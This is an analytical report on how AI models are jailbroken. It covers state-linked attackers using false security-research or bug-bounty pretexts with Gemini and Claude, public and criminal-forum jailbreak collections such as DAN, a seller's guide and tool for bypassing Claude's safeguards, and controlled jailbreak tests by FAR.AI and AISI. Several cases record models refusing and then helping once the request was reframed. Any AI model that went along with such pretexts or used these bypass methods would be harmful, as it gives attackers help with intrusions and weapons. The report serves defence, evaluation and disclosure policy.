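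In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike, a testing framework also found on Zenity's bait servers. It then directed the model to analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States. The group may really have been trying out HexStrike. A pretext can be mostly true and mislead only about whom the user works for and whether the targets agreed.

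The same report describes one of the few published failed attempts. UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that Google prohibits. Google doesn't mention a cover story in this case, so the refusals don't show that Gemini can detect one.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing the software of an embedded device, a category that includes home routers. The audit was a false claim about the user, whereas the role was only an instruction to the model. The claim was plausible because researchers do take apart their own routers to look for flaws. To recognize the lie, Gemini would have had to know what the group planned to do with any flaw it found. Google quotes the prompt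 but not the answer, so this example is evidence only of an attempt.

Google also found a pretext in PROMPTSPY, a malware program for Android phones. It carries a fixed prompt that gives Gemini a harmless role and asks it to locate items on the screen. The malware then uses the answers to tap and swipe on the victim's phone. Its developer only had to find effective wording once, and each infected phone can send the same prompt again automatically.

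### The cases compared

| Case | Pretext | Did the model resist? | What ended the activity | Who vouches for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Security firm doing defensive tests | Anthropic doesn't say | Anthropic noticed sustained activity and banned accounts; other teams may have kept access | Anthropic alone |
| Mexican government | Bug bounty | Yes, at first and at times later | Unclear; the bans may have come after the theft | Gambit, with Dragos on the water utility; both developers confirm misuse; some agencies deny a breach |
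| Capture-the-flag player | Hacking contest | Refused, then helped | Google disabled the hacker's accounts | Google alone |
| TEMP.Zagros | Student or author of a paper | Yes | Google disabled accounts and used the leaked server details | Google alone |
| APT31 | Researcher trying out a tool | Google mentions safety responses without detail | Google disabled accounts | Google alone |

No refusal in the table ended an operation. Where the accounts record resistance, the attacker came back with a different story or a different kind of request. In the Mexican and capture-the-flag cases, the model's first assessment was correct, and the developer's records would have shown that the user had just asked for much the same thing under a less acceptable description. The safeguards in these cases failed to apply that first assessment to the later requests.

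Anthropic and Google could read whole conversations, but nobody else can check their descriptions. Outsiders have examined the Mexican files, but those contain only what the attacker happened to leave behind.

### How typical these intrusions are

Guru and colleagues studied a much larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

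Most of these people were preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code from security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The two best-known cases, GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico, are unusual because both did this. A developer that studied only these cases would watch for an agent moving through a victim's network and could overlook the more common user who wants malware written.

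Counting suspicious techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. It used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk, and some low-risk accounts used more. The researchers gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it linked the steps together, with Claude running the tools and choosing what to do next.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to users asking for more help inside live networks, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic devised the risk score, which draws on its safety classifiers. The score measures how worrying an account's activity looks, and an account can score highly without any evidence that an attack succeeded.

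None of the 13,873 observations records a pretext or a refusal. The catalogue was designed to classify what intruders do to computers, so it has a category for hiding from antivirus software but none for lying to an AI model. The sample is also likely to underrepresent people who lied carefully. Anthropic had to detect an account before banning it, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activities they knew in enough detail to classify. Someone who divided a project into harmless-looking pieces would be more likely both to avoid detection and to leave too little detail to classify.

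### The attempts nobody reports

Intrusion reports and leftover logs mostly leave out failed attempts, and even a developer may never look at a conversation that ended in a refusal. The published successes would look much the same whether a few people tried pretexts that usually worked or a great many people tried pretexts that worked once in a thousand attempts. The reporting on UNC795 does include failures, but Google had other reasons to be interested in that group.

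The cases are also becoming dated. Anthropic's representative told Bloomberg that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included probes that can disrupt misuse. Guru and colleagues report that the company has since added real-time blocking on its most capable models and now routes higher-risk security work through a verification programme. The first 40 minutes of the Mexican case might go differently today, but we can't measure the difference using a case from 2025.

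Anthropic and Google could publish the number of security requests that their models refuse, which would help but would not show how many attacks were prevented. An honest tester who can't prove her authorization and a thief who has made his up may send the same request and get the same refusal. If both then log off, the developer can't tell which refusal stopped a crime.

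## Jailbreaks shared in public and on criminal forums

Most of the attackers in those intrusions made up their own story to tell the model, but other users copy a jailbreak that somebody else wrote. People share these prompts on forums, chat servers and dedicated websites, where researchers can collect them whether or not they work. But researchers can't tell from a forum post who copied the prompt or what they did with it.

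### The first collections, from 2023 and 2024

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind. The researchers gathered 15,140 chatbot prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on tags that users had attached. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 and almost always agreed.

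Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active user posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, then the standard model in ChatGPT, to newer models.

The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by comparing their wording. The small families typically lasted about six weeks and involved two accounts, while the largest lasted about seven months and involved 24 accounts on average. The oldest and most widespread family asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules.

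Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites about 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to move from Discord to Reddit. This delay appears to have been deliberate, since Discord members asked one another to keep the prompts off public sites to avoid detection. By 2023, some jailbreak writers evidently believed that publishing a prompt would make it stop working sooner.

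A prompt can circulate long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts from the eleven largest families. They paired each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted and asked every combination five times. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered the question instead of refusing or speaking in generalities.

GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the questions on average when a jailbreak was attached to them. That figure overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 41% of the same questions without one. Many were about political campaigning or legal advice, which the policy restricted but the model readily helped with. The jailbreaks made much more difference on questions about fraud, raising the share answered from 0.7% to 63.2%.

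The researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts did almost as well on the June 2023 version (67.1%) as on the March one, but their success rate fell to 10.3% on the November version. With only three versions tested, the results can't show how long the prompts lasted more precisely than that they lost most of their effect between June and November.

The November version answered as many of the restricted questions as before when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the subjects. But it refused even a simple sum when the researchers included one of the failed jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the text of the jailbreak. Small changes to the wording often defeated this safeguard. Altering a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate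 from 47.7% to 85.7%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 prompts from many of the same places. They discarded prompts that forum users had voted down, so their collection leans towards prompts that worked. One of their five categories, disguised intent, includes prompts that present a harmful request as research or testing, so some of the jailbreaks in circulation were ready-made pretexts.

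Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants succeeded. An AI-assisted tool then reworked 766 failed prompts, and 729 of them produced harmful content. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, all now long out of date. People could often write their own jailbreaks for models that weak, so copying one saved them little effort.

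### What publication changes

Finding a jailbreak has become harder since then, at least for the most closely guarded subjects, where Davies and his team needed hours to find one. A published jailbreak is therefore more useful both to users who couldn't have found it themselves and to the developer, who can copy it and train a safeguard to recognize it.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a jailbreak detector worked over time. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They estimated each jailbreak's popularity on a given day from archived votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but missed 5.5% nine months later.

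Retraining the detector every week fixed most of this. It learned from its own earlier judgements, with no new labels from people, and the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3% while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The method worked because most new public jailbreaks resembled older ones. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, which is reasonable for people who paste in a jailbreak they found but less so for people who write jailbreaks.

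The researchers also tried a detector that relies on universal jailbreaks working with many different harmful requests. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches it to other known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some unfamiliar kinds that the retrained one missed. A pretext would probably be harder to catch this way, because a story about testing one company's login server won't get a model to answer a question about explosives.

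Later collections suggest that a copied prompt now seldom works. In *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of the jailbreaks collected first appeared on Discord. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, which came from different prompts and models. A patient user could still succeed, since 25 independent attempts at 2.8% each give about even odds that at least one works. But the developer could notice so many failures from one account.

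People on criminal forums have seen the same decline. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point's research group, describes users asking for Claude jailbreaks and being told that the easy public ones are gone. Others complained that Reddit had banned jailbreak groups and that writing a new jailbreak was expensive because developers eventually close the accounts. Check Point also found a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code that worked through a configuration file the agent reads when it starts, much like the stored authorizations in the Talos logs. Screenshots seemed to show it producing malware, but they came from the people distributing it.

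### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, he said he used several agents and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

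Anthropic replied that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and others contained general information that was already public. It found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

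The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's standard requires getting past the core safeguards and obtaining meaningful help with something dangerous. In ordinary usage, it is enough to persuade the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even if the classifiers would still block anything worse. Both sides could therefore be right about some of the screenshots.

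They also disagree about facts, and screenshots are poor evidence because they don't establish which model wrote an answer. Fable 5 routes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the answers may have come from the older model, which would fit Anthropic's first objection. Anthropic can check its own records, but it has the most to lose from a confirmed jailbreak. An outside group could have rerun the prompts, but Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12 to comply with US export controls.

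In one outside test before the withdrawal, 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. It reported that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the withdrawal cut the test short. 0DIN promotes its own scanner for such tests and benefits if companies believe that no model is safe. Even so, the results suggest that known jailbreaks work less well on newer models, though some still worked on Fable 5.

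### From a forum tutorial to a product

Criminals may also share jailbreaks to earn trust on a forum. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (2026), Etay Maor, who heads threat intelligence at the network security company Cato Networks, follows a seller who calls himself Trim. On March 13, 2026, Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a guide to six ways around the safeguards of Claude Opus. He said he was new there and wanted to earn trust by offering something useful.

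(Infosecurity Magazine dates the post March 31. That fits better with Maor's remark that Trim's next major post came nearly three months later, on June 21, but Maor gives the earlier date twice.)

At least one of the six methods was a pretext, in which the user first poses as a legitimate auditor. Trim claimed that another worked in 90% of cases. A forum member replied that the methods worked, but nobody has published a test of Trim's claim. Trim also recommended other models to try when Claude refused and told readers where to buy a black-market Claude access key for $4.

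A cheap key makes bans less of a deterrent. The forum users in Check Point's report saw losing their accounts as a major drawback of developing jailbreaks. A person who can replace an account for $4 can afford to lose several, and the replacement will probably be in someone else's name.

In June, Trim announced AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for weaknesses. It combines 14 ordinary scanning tools with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, which users can run on their own computers, writes the reports. Trim said the product could assess a website and deliver a report in under ten minutes.

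Buyers of a product like this enter a web address and never see the jailbreak prompt, so only the seller needs to know it. The seller can revise the prompt whenever it stops working and keep its exact wording off the forum, where a developer might find it. But every scan sends requests through Anthropic's service. If Trim reuses the same instructions each time, Anthropic could learn to recognize them and find every account that sends them.

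Maor describes the tool as commercially deployed, but he names no paying customer and no victim. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money. Most of what is known about the tool comes from its maker's advertising.

Maor also makes too much of Trim's statement that the instructions he gave Opus 4.8 came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor argues that such a leak shows attackers exactly which rules to work around, but Anthropic has never confirmed that the prompt Pliny published is real, and Maor doesn't establish whether Trim used that one. If it is real, it could help someone argue with the model, but Fable 5's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately, and Trim's product used an older model anyway.

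### Why a developer can patch one model and not another

A developer that learns of a jailbreak for a closed model can add examples of it to a classifier's training data, check that the updated classifier still allows harmless requests, and deploy it for all users at once. Piet and colleagues point out that updating a separate detector is much faster and cheaper than retraining the model itself. The developer can also search its stored conversations for anyone who used the jailbreak before the fix.

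A developer that releases a model's weights gives up this control. It can publish a safer version later, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker whose copy answers his questions has no reason to replace it.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, for FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. They asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It refused every direct request.

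Testers tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without any change and took about 15 minutes of effort. A second attack, which took about 45 minutes to develop, gave the user a false identity with special authorization and succeeded 99.6% of the time. A third made it appear that the model had already judged the request safe and succeeded just as often. On biology, chemistry and coding tasks, the jailbroken model performed nearly as well as it did normally.

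The second result shows how effective a false claim of authority can be against a model with weak refusal training. The model refused 100% of direct requests, so anyone who tested it only with those would have concluded that it was safe.

Struppek and colleagues sent their requests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier or blocked the old jailbreak even though the weights were public. The test therefore shows a developer failing to use an available fix, and a company with a closed model could fail in the same way. FAR.AI presents the case as a danger of releasing weights, which the test doesn't quite demonstrate. Releasing the weights does make a difference when other people run their own copies, because DeepSeek can't protect those.

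A shared jailbreak prompt is most useful to someone who lacks the equipment to run a model and remove its refusals, and so depends on another company's service.

### Running a model at home

Criminals have reason to run their own models, because nobody can then ban them, read their requests or add a new safeguard overnight. Check Point found forum users at every skill level exploring this option, but few had made it work well. Forum users discussed costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and admitted that the models often made things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive".

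Most of the users in Check Point's report stayed with commercial models and compared how strict they were. That explains why there is still a market for jailbreaks of closed models when anyone can download a model with few safeguards. It also suggests that the safeguards hinder people, who often keep trying to get past them when the only way to avoid them is to use a worse model.

This may not last. Check Point's evidence dates from January and February 2026, and Struppek and colleagues wrote in May that open-weight models were approaching the best closed ones. The attacker in the Talos collection who switched to an uncensored model found it good enough for his work. Trim already used GLM-5 for part of his product, but he still used Claude for the most serious flaws.

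### Whether to publish

Someone who discovers a jailbreak can post it, report it privately or keep it to themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have made private reporting so unattractive that researchers publish instead. Their essay, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, appeared in the magazine *AI Frontiers* in August. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have dealt with developers as researchers.

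The argument for publishing jailbreaks is that developers have reasons to keep them quiet. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and they usually judge the severity of reports themselves. If a report also stays secret, policymakers and customers can't tell whether the company rated it fairly or fixed the problem promptly. A public post puts pressure on the developer and alerts competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

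The case for private reporting is that criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and collecting dangerous instructions from a model may take only an afternoon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this point. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it.

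How much a delay helps depends on whether the developer can fix the problem. Google argues that fixing such issues takes long-term work across several disciplines and that a disclosure programme is therefore the wrong approach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The studies of shared prompts support them on copied text. OpenAI disabled most of the prompts in the 2023 collection within months, and the retrained detector kept up with new ones. But many of the old prompts worked again once reworded, and one of the researchers found that combinations of simple public techniques still produced universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A developer can usually block a known prompt, but it has a much harder time stopping the underlying idea from working, and Google has a point there.

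A cover story is harder still to fix in this way, because honest bounty hunters make the same claim.

### What the reward programmes accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders any definite way to report a jailbreak. Their programmes accept quite different things.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private bounties | Those that produce CBRN content | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all findings |
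| OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty | None | Pays for other safety flaws, such as hijacked agents |
| Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Those that produce CBRN content | Researchers must apply and stay silent even about fixed jailbreaks unless Anthropic agrees |
| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme | Those that get cyberattack help from Fable 5 | Anyone may submit; no payment or non-disclosure agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
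| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | None | Any disclosure programmes they run cover conventional security flaws |

Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* explains that OpenAI's public programme pays for prompt injections that work at least half the time, but not for jailbreaks. The programme also excludes widely known problems, so a researcher couldn't collect a reward for copying one from a forum.

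A researcher who finds that a false claim of authorization gets hacking help from Fable 5 can report it to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list no comparable way to report a hacking jailbreak to OpenAI, though they mention that someone recently found a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two authors think that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because of outside pressure, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons. The timing supports this view, since the programme followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. A less cynical explanation is that a detailed account of a hacking jailbreak may help defenders, whereas the output of a biological one could remain dangerous long after the developer has fixed the model. This would justify keeping the output secret, but not permanently banning people from saying that the jailbreak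 existed.

Anthropic has warned, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that researchers without a well-paid legitimate outlet might sell jailbreaks to criminals, but its programme for Fable 5 pays nothing.

At other companies, reports of jailbreaks can go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but its form has no place to explain the method, and the user never learns whether anyone read the report.

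### Borrowing the rules for software flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the practice that software companies use for security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company has a few months to fix it, and the researcher may then publish. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated this process since 1988 when a flaw affects several companies, so that none of them can suppress the flaw indefinitely.

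Their first proposals are for developers. Non-disclosure agreements should let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers should publish their standards for grading jailbreaks, run their programmes all year and share what they learn. The two authors also support a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic and several partners have drafted.

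Later, they would like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and pay the researcher. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them. FAR.AI would be a natural candidate to work with such a body, but independent researchers would benefit more because FAR.AI already has contacts inside the companies.

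The rules for disclosing software flaws don't fit jailbreaks perfectly. A software update usually removes the flaw, so publishing the details afterwards does little harm to anyone who has installed it. But a fixed jailbreak may work again with different wording, and a full description would help people find that wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Readers of the public version couldn't then check how severe the jailbreak was, so the plan needs a grader who doesn't work for the developer.

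For open-weight models, waiting for a fix before publishing a jailbreak makes sense only for services that the developer or another company runs. FAR.AI reports jailbreaks privately when a developer can patch them and shares the others more widely, so that people can decide whether to rely on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it published the success rates and the general type of each attack. Withholding these details would have offered little protection, since the most effective of the three jailbreaks was already on social media.

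In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Researchers can use it to report a jailbreak that affects several companies, but those companies can still choose not to respond.

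## Controlled tests of how well closed models hold

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI sent the same jailbreaks to closed models from four companies and counted both failures and successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, fictional documents, encodings and false claims of authority. Most came from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. The testers adapted most of the techniques instead of copying them word for word. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced colleague put together another 500 by hand.

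The researchers tested the combinations on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were for technical details with almost no innocent use, and the other half made a harmful aim clear.

FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. An answer counted as a success only if it gave usable help, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. A small OpenAI model scored the answers. To save money, the testers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than four worked. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would fail this screen about 3% of the time, so the screen should have removed few universal jailbreaks.

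| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 77% of the expert's choices were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and 46% were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. The expert succeeded mostly in the same domains as the random search, by selecting the techniques that work. Knowing which public techniques still work evidently helps an attacker a lot, even one who doesn't invent any new ones.

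The true counts for the two weaker models are probably higher. When people checked 600 of the scorer's verdicts, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses fell evenly across the requests, a jailbreak had to work on about 98% of them to score 75%. The scorer probably missed few successes on the stronger models, since the checkers found none in a random sample of 200 answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

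Without a jailbreak, the four models looked nearly alike. The testers made each of the 360 requests ten times and counted a model as complying with a request if it answered at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. Testing with direct requests alone would have missed the difference between the models, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

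The safeguards held better for biology. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. All four services also blocked most of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 97% or more of them at that stage but none of the cyber requests, which suggests that Google had put a filter in front of the model for biology and not for hacking.

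Blocking requests before the model answers can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost none of the plain chemical requests this way, yet no chemical jailbreak worked on it, while Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of them and several jailbreaks worked. OpenAI's protection in chemistry presumably comes from refusal training or checks on the answer.

### What a price of $58 means

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found. The whole search on Grok 4.5 therefore cost about $3,650. In the cyber domain alone, the average was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

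Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and needs to be sure that it works. He takes the combinations one at a time, tries each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about 100 before he trusts them. Roughly,

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one succeeds.

The researchers then correct for near-duplicates, since ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer separate ways in than ten different tricks. With this correction, the estimated cost of a cyber jailbreak is $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Grok 4.5 estimate is more than eight times the $24 in the announcement for the same model and domain. The ranking of the models stays the same under every variation Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

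Both estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of gathering 67 techniques and writing software to combine them, which would cost a beginner far more than $58.

FAR.AI couldn't break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak of either model, if one exists. The estimate comes from a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing every working one in n random draws would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in 1,000 work.

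FAR.AI's result is compatible with three in 1,000 combinations working, which would mean some 300,000 jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations that its sample happened to miss. The same $14,200 figure appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search also found no working jailbreak. The figure reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't show which of the models it failed to break is stronger.

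### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several leading developers already run. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal activity, independent filters on requests and answers, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

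Failing the standard is therefore more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has a weakness that competitors have already fixed. To pass, a model only has to withstand a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses because they cost much more to run, but these methods often work best on the most heavily guarded models.

The testers also sent ordinary chat messages and gave the models no tools. Most of the intrusions in the attackers' logs involved agents that ran commands over many steps, and a model that scores well in chat may behave differently as an agent.

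### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists need to break a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025 and covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

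Safeguards had become much harder to get around, at least in some areas. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards with a publicly known jailbreak. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

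Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI doesn't name them. They may come from different companies, in which case part of the difference reflects who built them rather than when they were built. Davies reported that among recent models from different providers, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

AISI found little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI. It measured capability by the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight line through the capability scores accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies noted that the line slopes slightly upwards, but that might be because a company that can afford a very capable model can also afford better safeguards.

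AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. Timm and colleagues' results for two versions of Grok also suggest this. Grok 4.5 no longer yielded the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it yielded about as many as before, or more, in the other four domains. A new filter for biology would produce this pattern, whereas a general improvement in judgement should have helped in all five domains.

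A model's rank also depends on which attacks a tester picks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resistance to several kinds of jailbreak. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and Gemini 3 scored 95 on one set of direct attacks, but they scored 38 and 20 against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's answers. Two unmodified open-weight Qwen models scored higher than every closed model in the comparison.

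### Why the tests disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that AISI found a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits.

The two groups' results had already differed for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI later found no such jailbreak for that model either.

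| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The ordinary paid service | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and each classifier verdict as it happened |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | New jailbreaks by specialists, over several rounds |
| Tasks | Chat requests with little or no innocent use | Cyber requests, including long tasks for agents |
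| Version | The service in mid-July 2026 | Successive versions, which OpenAI patched after each report |

It probably helped AISI's testers a great deal that they could read the monitor's reasons for blocking an answer and change the attack accordingly. An ordinary user sees that an answer was blocked but has to guess why. Nobody has published how long the same specialists would take without seeing those reasons, which would be the best measure of the risk from a skilled criminal.

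How well a model holds also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. FAR.AI's $14,200 figure applies to someone who draws combinations at random. Six hours of a specialist's time would normally cost much less, so the figure doesn't show what an expert would have to spend.

The groups also mean different things by a universal cyber jailbreak. FAR.AI chose requests that almost no honest person would make. AISI's successes include finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. OpenAI has to allow some of this dual-use work, which makes it harder to filter. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology conversations but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

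Finally, FAR.AI tested the service after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones, and OpenAI's experience supports that. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model completed 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI had strengthened them. OpenAI fixed that attack, but judging by AISI's record, a specialist with privileged access could quickly find another.

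Both results can therefore be right. GPT-5.6 Sol resists people who recombine public techniques, but specialists who can watch its defences at work get past them. Neither group tested the case in between, a skilled attacker with an ordinary account and a few weeks to spare.

Fable 5's clean result has similar limits. FAR.AI tested the model in July, after Anthropic put it back into service, so the result can't settle the dispute over the jailbreak Amazon reported in June.

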